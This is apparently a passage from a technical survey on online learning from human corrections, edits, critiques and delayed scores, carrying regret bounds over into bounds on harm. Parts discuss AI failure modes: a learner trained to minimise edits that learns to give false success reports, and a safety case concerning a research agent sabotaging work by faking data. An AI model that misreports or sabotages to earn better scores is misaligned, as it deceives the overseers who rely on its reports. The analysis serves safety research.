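Users often fix an answer without reaching the best possible one. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, analyse a learner that presents an output $y_t$ and receives a somewhat better one, $\bar y_t$. They call the feedback $\alpha$-*informative* if each correction closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap to the best output $y_t^\star$:

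$$U(\bar y_t)-U(y_t)\;\ge\;\alpha\big(U(y_t^\star)-U(y_t)\big)-\xi_t$$

The learner never observes the utility $U(y)=w^\star\!\cdot\phi(y)$, which is linear in a known embedding $\phi$ of the output and prompt. The slack $\xi_t$ is zero for a good correction and measures how far a bad one falls short.

Their algorithm, the *preference perceptron*, always presents the output with the highest predicted utility $w_t\cdot\phi(y)$. After a correction, it adds $\phi(\bar y_t)-\phi(y_t)$ to its weights. The correction's predicted utility was no higher than that of the presented output, so the added vector never points in the same direction as $w_t$. If embeddings have length at most $R$, the squared length of the weights therefore grows by at most $4R^2$ per round. Starting from zero,

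$$\|w_{T+1}\|\le2R\sqrt T,\qquad w^\star\!\cdot w_{T+1}=\sum_{t=1}^T\big(U(\bar y_t)-U(y_t)\big)$$

The second expression is the total improvement from all corrections. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed $2R\|w^\star\|\sqrt T$. Dividing by $\alpha$ turns improvements into gaps and gives

$$\text{average regret}\;\le\;\frac{2R\|w^\star\|}{\alpha\sqrt T}+\frac1{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^T\xi_t$$

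Neither $K$ nor the embedding dimension $d$ appears in the regret bound. With $R=\|w^\star\|=1$, $\alpha=0.1$ and no slack, the bound on average regret falls below 0.05 after 160,000 rounds. The full bound for OFUL, which learns from scores, takes about 13 trillion rounds to reach the same level when $d=4{,}096$.

The improvement comes from having the user explore instead of the learner. Each correction already points in a good direction of the embedding space, so the learner never has to show anyone an experimental answer. The correction may also be a text that the model would almost never sample. When a user changes "passes" to "fails", the coding agent gets an example that it would otherwise need a million attempts to produce.

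Finding the output with the highest predicted utility still requires a search over $K$ texts. But an imperfect search is enough if it returns an output whose predicted utility is at least that of the user's correction, because the proof uses only this fact about the presented output.

The rate $1/\sqrt T$ is the best possible in general, even with perfect corrections. In the example that proves this, each prompt uses a new direction of the embedding space, so no correction helps with any later prompt. Updating only every $k$ rounds multiplies the first term by $\sqrt k$. If one unit of utility is worth \$10 and $\alpha=0.1$, the bound over 100 million decisions is \$2 million with an update after every decision and about \$63 million with an update after every 1,000 decisions.

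Shivaswamy and Joachims checked whether users provide usable corrections with data from a study in which 16 students answered ten questions using Google. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the list and compared the new ranking with the original, using relevance judgments from five assessors. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. It was also usually better when the experimenters had shown some students the results in reverse order. These figures are for search rankings and are of little use for estimating $\alpha$ when people correct essays or code.

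### Learning from user edits

Writing assistants and coding tools already collect corrections whenever a user edits a draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to learn from these edits. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, to prefer the edited text to the draft, or to minimize how much users edit.

The analysis assumes that a user turns any draft into the single best response with probability at least $\gamma$, and that users are more likely to edit toward responses that the optimal policy favours. Under these assumptions, one round of edits multiplies the distance between the model's distribution and the optimal one by at most $1-\gamma$. If the distance starts at 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and $\gamma=0.3$, a model that imitates the edits perfectly can still be 0.56 away, and more edits of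 the same drafts don't help. Ten rounds of editing new drafts and retraining would bring the distance to at most about 0.02.

The guarantee for learning from preferences doesn't depend on $\gamma$, but it requires good coverage and contains a factor that grows exponentially with the allowed range of rewards. The guarantee for learning from costs contains the eluder dimension. None of the three bounds contains $K$ explicitly, though it can return through the assumptions. In an example that the paper gives to show that they can hold, the strength $\beta$ of the KL penalty has to satisfy

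$$e^{\delta\gamma/\beta}=\frac{1+(K-1)\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\delta$ is the cost of an edit. For $K=10^{500}$, $\gamma=0.3$ and $\delta=1$, this requires $\beta\approx0.00026$, and the preference bound contains a factor of $1/\beta^2$, or about 15 million. That is still far better than a factor of $K$. It is harder to believe that users write the one best text out of $10^{500}$ with any fixed probability.

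The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B as the assistant and Qwen 3 32B as a simulated user with hidden style preferences. The logs contained 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. A strong user edited for every preference, while a weak user edited for a random subset of them. The table gives the average amount a strong user then edited over 200 new tasks, relative to response length.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's logs | Summaries, weak user's logs | Emails, strong user's logs | Emails, weak user's logs |
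|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit over the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation worked much better with the strong user's summaries than with the weak user's. No single method was best in every setting. In the last row, UCB applies the finite-class approach by treating the three trained models as arms, and it incurs the editing cost of whichever one it uses. Its average cost was never more than about 0.08 above the best method's, although results varied considerably between the three runs.

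### Training on critiques

A critique can help a model write an answer that it would rarely produce unprompted. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have a model answer a question, read a critique and try again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole exchange improved the second attempt but hardly the first, and users usually want a good first answer. Their method, RLTF-SD, therefore trains the model to produce the revised answer when given the original question without the critique.

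An unbiased update would weight each revised answer by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with the critique. If a model writes an honest admission of failure half the time after a critique but only once in a million attempts without one, this weight is $2\times10^{-6}$, and the model learns almost nothing from the admission. Dropping the weight makes the update 500,000 times larger. Song and colleagues found that these weights made training noisy and that dropping them worked better. However, dropping them biases the estimates, and Christiano's low-stakes argument assumes unbiased ones.

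The choice of baseline matters too. Suppose 10% of first attempts and 99% of second attempts are correct, with 16 answers per question. Subtracting the average score of the second attempts gives no update when all 16 are correct, which happens 85% of the time. RLTF-SD subtracts the average score of the first attempts, so each correct second attempt still has a weight of about 0.9.

A second method, RLTF-FM, also trains the model to predict the critique. The model can then learn even from a group of answers that all fail, and it can later criticize its own drafts. Song and colleagues report that both methods beat standard GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

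Other methods use the model conditioned on the feedback as a teacher and train a student to match its probabilities through on-policy distillation. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving toward such a teacher can make the student worse, even when the teacher earns more reward than the student, and that training can converge to a suboptimal policy.

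A single step can do this. Suppose answers A and B are correct and C is wrong. The student gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.55, $10^{-6}$ and 0.45, so the teacher is correct 55% of the time and the student 50%. In a model with one adjustable number per answer, a small gradient step on $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm T})$ mainly lowers the probability of B, which the teacher almost never writes. About 56% of that lost probability goes to A and 44% to C, so the student's success rate falls.

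The paper's alternative, DistIL, trains the student to predict what the teacher would write at the prefixes the student visits. In the example, this raises the student's success rate. The paper proves that moving the student toward a better teacher this way improves expected reward under standard local assumptions. The method also works when the teacher supplies only samples, as with an outside model whose probabilities the developer can't see.

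### Misread feedback and unseen faults

All of these guarantees depend on what the critic notices and on how the learner interprets it. HELiX tolerates a verifier that misreads individual comments as long as its errors average out. If the verifier is consistently wrong by up to $\Delta$, the regret bound gains a term of order $\sqrt\Delta$ per round. With $\Delta=0.01$, that is 0.1 per round, ignoring constants, or \$100 million over 100 million decisions if each mistake costs \$10. An error of 0.01 in translating hypotheses into rewards adds at most 0.02 per round, or \$20 million.

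Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found that the model's three hypotheses included the true one in about 96% of steps. In Battleship, however, the feedback is always accurate and shows plainly whether a shot hit. Even so, in one of their published transcripts the model looks for a two-cell ship, although their description of the game lists ships of three, four and five cells. The scoring step gave the shot based on this mistake the highest possible score.

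When a user leaves an answer unchanged although a better one exists, the coactive bound on total regret grows by the whole gap between that answer and the best one. The correction closes none of the gap, so the slack is $\alpha$ times the gap, and the bound divides the slack by $\alpha$. If users overlook a \$10 mistake in 2% of decisions, this adds \$20 million to the bound over 100 million decisions, however long the learner trains. Mistaken corrections can add more than the damage they do to the answer. With $\alpha=0.1$, a correction that makes a perfect answer worse by 0.1 adds 1 to the bound, because it can also mislead the learner in later rounds.

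A loss based on user edits misses faults that the user doesn't notice. A user who believes a false report of success doesn't edit it, so its loss is zero. An honest report that one test fails may prompt the user to rewrite half the message. A learner that minimizes edits would then learn to produce the false report, and its measured regret would fall even as the harm grew.

Criticism in natural language can have the same effect. Suppose a reviewer thanks the agent for the false report and replies to the honest one with "this isn't good enough". This feedback conflicts with the hypothesis that honesty is better, so HELiX would discard that hypothesis. Once every remaining hypothesis favours the false report, HELiX stops exploring and writes that report in every later round. Giving the reviewer the test log would solve this case, but not one in which the program has a security hole that no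 test covers.

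## From a regret bound to a bound on harm

A learner's measured regret can fall while the harm it does grows, so a regret bound limits harm only if the scores track the damage. Suppose output $y$ in round $t$ does $h_t(y)$ dollars of harm, at most $\rho$, and the overseer's score is exactly $r_t(y)=1-h_t(y)/\rho$. Adding and subtracting the comparator's harm gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T h_t(y_t)=\sum_{t=1}^T h_t(\pi^\star)+\rho\sum_{t=1}^T\big(r_t(\pi^\star)-r_t(y_t)\big)$$

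The last sum is regret. Real scores contain errors, which add the same linear term as a reward model's errors do, and real training lags behind deployment. Allowing for both,

$$\text{total harm}\;\le\;H(\pi^\star)+\rho\,\mathrm{Regret}_T(k)+\rho\,(u+o)\,T$$

Here $H(\pi^\star)$ is the comparator's total harm, and $\mathrm{Regret}_T(k)$ is regret measured by the overseer's scores when retraining lags $k$ decisions behind. On average, the overseer underrates the comparator's outputs by $u$ and overrates the system's by $o$.

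In the earlier example of 64 checkpoints with \$10 mistakes, the first two terms came to \$22.3 million over 100 million decisions. Scoring errors with $u+o=0.01$ would add \$10 million.

The comparator's harm is the harm it would do on the inputs the system actually receives, which the system may have made worse. Suppose a coding agent makes a careless change that adds \$1 to the cost of each of the next 1,000 tasks, whichever model does them. Regret on those tasks doesn't include the \$1,000, because the comparator would have incurred it too. In Christiano's $U_t$, the later costs count against the original decision. But then $\rho$ must be at least \$1,000 instead of \$10, which makes the regret term 100 times larger.

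Scores can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Christiano warned that a world of low-stakes decisions can still be very risky. If safeguards split every big change into thousands of small pieces, the situation can deteriorate piece by piece while no human understands any of them. Each piece would get a good score, but the harm would appear in $o$.

### How much delay costs

Christiano's target of $\rho k\sqrt T$ grows in proportion to the delay. For bandits, a simple method already does better. As *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) describes it, the method runs several copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy gets its last score before it has to decide again. With $k$ copies, each makes $T/k$ decisions without any delay. If regret without delay is $c\sqrt T$, the total is

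$$k\cdot c\sqrt{T/k}=c\sqrt{kT}$$

so a delay of 1,000 decisions multiplies regret by about 32 instead of 1,000.

Copies waste data because each learns from only a fraction of the scores. *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) cites a lower bound of order $\max\{\sqrt{KT},\sqrt{kT\ln K}\}$, where the delay no longer multiplies the number of outputs. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) achieves the sum of these two terms. The table treats the 64 checkpoints as ordinary arms and ignores constants.

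| How delay enters the bound | Regret | Loss over 100 million decisions, $k=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | $\sqrt{KT}$ | \$0.8 million |
| As a separate term | $\sqrt{KT}+\sqrt{kT\ln K}$ | \$7.2 million |
| Through rotating copies | $\sqrt{kKT}$ | \$25 million |
| As Christiano's factor $k$ | $k\sqrt{KT}$ | \$800 million |

With all $10^{500}$ texts as arms, the separate delay term would be about \$107 million, well below the maximum loss of \$1 billion. Delay is therefore not why the general bound is vacuous for text.

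These rates hold even if the scores change arbitrarily from round to round. If each output's scores come from a fixed distribution, delay only adds to regret, as *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) explains, and the added amount doesn't grow with $T$. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) relates this amount to the number of scores still missing at any one time. For linear rewards, *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) proves that the extra regret is at most on the order of the largest mean delay, regardless of the embedding's dimension. An average delay of 1,000 decisions would then cost about \$10,000.

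That last result assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the loss. In software it often does, because a syntax error shows up at once while a security hole may take months to find. A learner can limit how much delays weaken its bound by skipping the rounds with extreme delays and counting each as a complete loss. If 1,000 of the 100 million scores arrive only at the end of the run, skipping them adds at most \$10,000, whereas including them could add about \$6 million to the delay term. But if 2% of scores come too late to use, skipping them could add as much as \$20 million.

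### Regret left over after training

A regret bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. A commenter on Christiano's research agenda asked whether developers could use up the regret before deployment. Suppose the bound is $2\sqrt T$ and training lasts 100 million rounds. If the system has already accumulated the full 20,000 in regret that the bound allows, another million rounds can add only about 100.

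Christiano accepted the reasoning but called the plan "extremely infeasible". Developers would have to know the exact bound and find every possible mistake through adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make the model fail. If training produces a regret of only 5,000, the bound allows 15,000 more, so the system could get its next 15,000 decisions completely wrong, at a cost of \$150,000.

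Christiano intended instead to use the bound on average performance over a long sequence of tasks. The reader objected that the regret not yet incurred might occur after deployment, when human feedback could be too slow for fast AI systems. Christiano agreed that a change in the inputs could cause this, and said the same was true of any machine learning system. He hoped that training could break questions into pieces so simple that the human contribution would remain reliable on new inputs, or could remove the need for humans to contribute.

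The bound also applies only while the system keeps learning. If developers freeze the model after training, a new kind of input can make it fail on every later decision, and regret theorems do not limit the total harm.

### Exploring on a budget

Exploration can do harm, since each trial of an untested output may cost up to $\rho$. Suppose a developer has one trusted policy and 63 untested ones. Detecting a difference of 0.05 in average score takes on the order of 400 trials per policy, or about 25,000 in all. An algorithm with excellent long-run regret may run all of these trials at the start. If all the untested policies are bad, the trials could cost up to \$252,000 with $\rho=\$10$, or \$25 billion with $\rho=\$1$ million.

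Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require the learner to stay close to a trusted default at all times. If the default earns $\mu_0$ per round on average, the learner's total expected reward after every round $t$ must be at least $(1-\alpha)\mu_0t$. The surplus above this minimum is its *budget* for exploration:

$$Z_t=\sum_{s=1}^t\mu_{y_s}-(1-\alpha)\mu_0t$$

where $\mu_{y_s}$ is the average reward of the option chosen in round $s$. With $\mu_0=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, each round of the default adds 0.09 to the budget. Trying an option that scores 0 uses up 0.81, so nine safe rounds pay for one such trial.

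Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the option that ordinary UCB would choose. It then calculates a pessimistic estimate of the budget after that choice. If the estimate is at least zero, it goes ahead, and otherwise it uses the default. With high probability, it satisfies the constraint in every round, and its regret with $K$ alternatives is of order

$$\sqrt{KT}+\frac{K}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

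up to logarithmic factors. A simpler algorithm, BudgetFirst, uses the default until it has saved enough to cover the worst regret of ordinary UCB, which multiplies the regret by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$.

For 63 alternatives, $\mu_0=0.9$ and a strict limit of $\alpha=0.01$, the constraint adds about \$70,000 to a regret of about \$800,000 over 100 million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms. BudgetFirst could lose \$88 million. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ in the worst case. When the alternatives' scores can change arbitrarily, their method adds $K/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, or about \$7.8 million here, and they don't know whether a better method exists.

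This protection adds much less regret under full-information feedback. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work showed that a learner that sees all the scores can achieve constant regret against a default with almost no increase in its regret against the best option. A bandit learner has to use its budget to learn anything about the alternatives.

The constraint protects the default's performance even when every text is an arm, because the algorithm allows for an untried text scoring 0. But this protection doesn't help the learner improve. With $\alpha=0.01$, the learner could try a new text in about 1% of rounds, but almost all of these texts would be gibberish, so it would lose up to 1% of the default's reward for the whole run and learn almost nothing. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to changing contexts with linear rewards, where one trial gives information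 about many outputs. A deployed reference model could serve as its baseline, since developers would have plenty of data on that model's performance.

A running total also can't prevent a single disaster. The budget is based on a score of 0 being the worst possible result, so a mistake that does a thousand times more harm than expected would use up a budget that looked large enough.

### Paying to ask a person

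Asking about an output is often safer than trying it, but a person's time costs something. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study this trade-off in a toy problem. An agent has $N$ arms, and arm $a$ produces outcome 1 with probability $\phi_a$ and outcome 0 otherwise. The person's preference for outcome 1 on that arm is $\theta_a$, so the arm's average reward is

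$$\phi_a\theta_a+(1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a)$$

An arm with $\phi_a=0.9$ and $\theta_a=0.8$ has an average reward of 0.74. If the person had the opposite preference, with $\theta_a=0.2$, the average would be 0.26. The agent starts out knowing neither $\phi_a$ nor $\theta_a$, and it never sees its reward. It can use an arm and observe the outcome, or it can take a penalty of 1 to ask the person about an arm, and the person says yes with probability $\theta_a$.

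An agent that explores for a fixed period and then always exploits what it has learned has regret proportional to $T$, because it may have settled on the wrong arm. Jeon and Van Roy compare this to training a model on human feedback and then deploying it. Thompson sampling also fails, because it takes an action only if that action might be the best one. Asking always earns $-1$, so it is never the best action, and the agent never discovers what the person wants. (They also claim that it chooses arms uniformly. With three or more arms, this isn't quite right, because arms with more predictable outcomes are more likely to be best, but its regret still grows linearly.)

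*Information-directed sampling* instead minimizes the square of the expected regret divided by the expected information gained. Suppose using a familiar arm has an expected regret of 0.2 and provides 0.002 units of information, for a ratio of 20. Asking about a new arm has an expected regret of 1.8 but provides 0.19 units, for a ratio of about 17, so asking is the better choice. Once further questions provide only 0.01 units, the ratio rises to 324, and the agent stops asking. With $M$ actions, counting arms and questions, its regret is at most

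$$\sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\;M^{3/4}\,T^{3/4}$$

With 16 arms and 16 possible questions, this bound stays above 1 per round for about the first 23 billion rounds. In simulations of that size, regret grew only as roughly $\sqrt T$. Agents with fixed exploration periods tried each action 100 or 500 times and still often missed the best arm. For text, the factor $M^{3/4}$ is even worse than the usual $\sqrt K$, because every arm has its own unrelated preference.

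This measure of regret counts both harm and requests for supervision. Asking about 1% of decisions forever therefore gives linear regret, even if every output is perfect. A developer who wants to limit harm might happily accept that much supervision, so it makes sense to count questions separately.

### Asking a mentor when mistakes are irreversible

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, count the agent's questions to a mentor separately. In their model, the payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability that action $y$ avoids catastrophe on input $x$, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. It never observes a payoff, but it can ask the mentor to show what they would do on the current input.

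Sublinear regret is too weak a goal here. If each of 100 million decisions carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, the average risk is small, but a catastrophe is practically certain. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the *total* regret against the mentor to shrink toward zero, while the agent asks the mentor about an ever smaller share of inputs.

They prove that this is impossible in general. An adversary can divide the inputs into more regions than the agent can ask about and choose the safe action in each at random. The agent then has to guess in most regions, and about half its guesses are wrong. In the worst case, any agent that asks at a vanishing rate becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never causes one.

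The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn and advice carries over between similar inputs. The second assumption means that if the mentor would take some action on input $x'$, using that action on input $x$ increases the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. The algorithm runs Hedge over the policy class and asks for help when the mentor has never chosen its proposed action on a nearby input. Each answer shows which policies agree with the mentor, so the agent gets full information about the whole class without trying a dangerous action. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking for help with unfamiliar actions limits the risk from each mistake.

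With inputs in $n$ dimensions, total regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The table ignores constants and logarithms.

| Input dimensions | Factor in total regret after 100 million decisions | Share of decisions sent to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 4.6% |
| 10 | 0.42 | 64% |
| 4,096 | 0.998 | 99.9% |

For one-dimensional inputs, this means about 460 mistakes, each with a risk of about 5 in a million. For a typical language model's embedding, the mentor would have to handle practically everything. The method also counts any action that differs from the mentor's as a mistake, although two differently worded answers may be equally safe.

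*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to problems where actions affect later situations, sometimes irreversibly. Regret and the number of questions are both sublinear in this setting.

### A safety case built on a regret bound

The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues turns the low-stakes argument into a plan for a particular deployment. An AI company runs a research agent in an offline datacentre, where each run might last 12 hours and produce a research paper. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data. The case rests on four claims:

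1. Debate training has brought the agent close to a global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent errs in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Retraining every $k$ steps keeps its error rate during deployment below a somewhat higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. An agent with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

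A footnote gives a continuous version, with regret of order $\rho k\sqrt T+\rho\varepsilon'T$. With $\varepsilon'=0.01$, $k=1{,}000$ and the running example's other numbers, the first term is \$100 million and the second is \$10 million. If delay multiplied the first term by $\sqrt k$ instead of $k$, that term would be about \$3 million, and the second term, which comes from errors that debate fails to correct, would make up most of the bound.

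The first claim depends most directly on the kind of feedback. The judge scores only the arguments the debaters make, so this claim needs an exploration guarantee. With full information, training could reward an argument that a debater had withheld. The second claim, which concerns the reward itself, can fail if judges share a bias, or if a debater can win with an argument whose flaw neither debater has the computing power to find.

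Buhl and colleagues call the argument for the third claim straightforward if the developer retrains often enough. Retraining more often reduces $k$, but it doesn't remove the factor of $\sqrt K$ from the general bandit bound. The claim therefore needs either some structure in the judge's scores or a comparator that the agent can learn to match from the arguments it samples.

For the fourth claim, they estimate the number of bad actions, $Z$, that effective sabotage would require, and argue that the agent can't take that many in one run. They pessimistically assume that every error is as harmful as possible. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $Z=30$. The agent takes 10 bad actions per run on average, and if errors were independent, it would reach 30 in fewer than one run in a million. But an agent that took 1,000 bad actions in 1% of runs and none in the rest would have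 the same average error rate. The claim therefore needs a limit on errors within each run. Resetting the datacentre between runs helps stop errors from adding up across runs, but doesn't prevent them from clustering in one.

In a high-stakes deployment, the third and fourth claims fail because the harm may be done before retraining can correct the agent. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying similar training to candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They think this might repair the third claim but would only partly repair the fourth.
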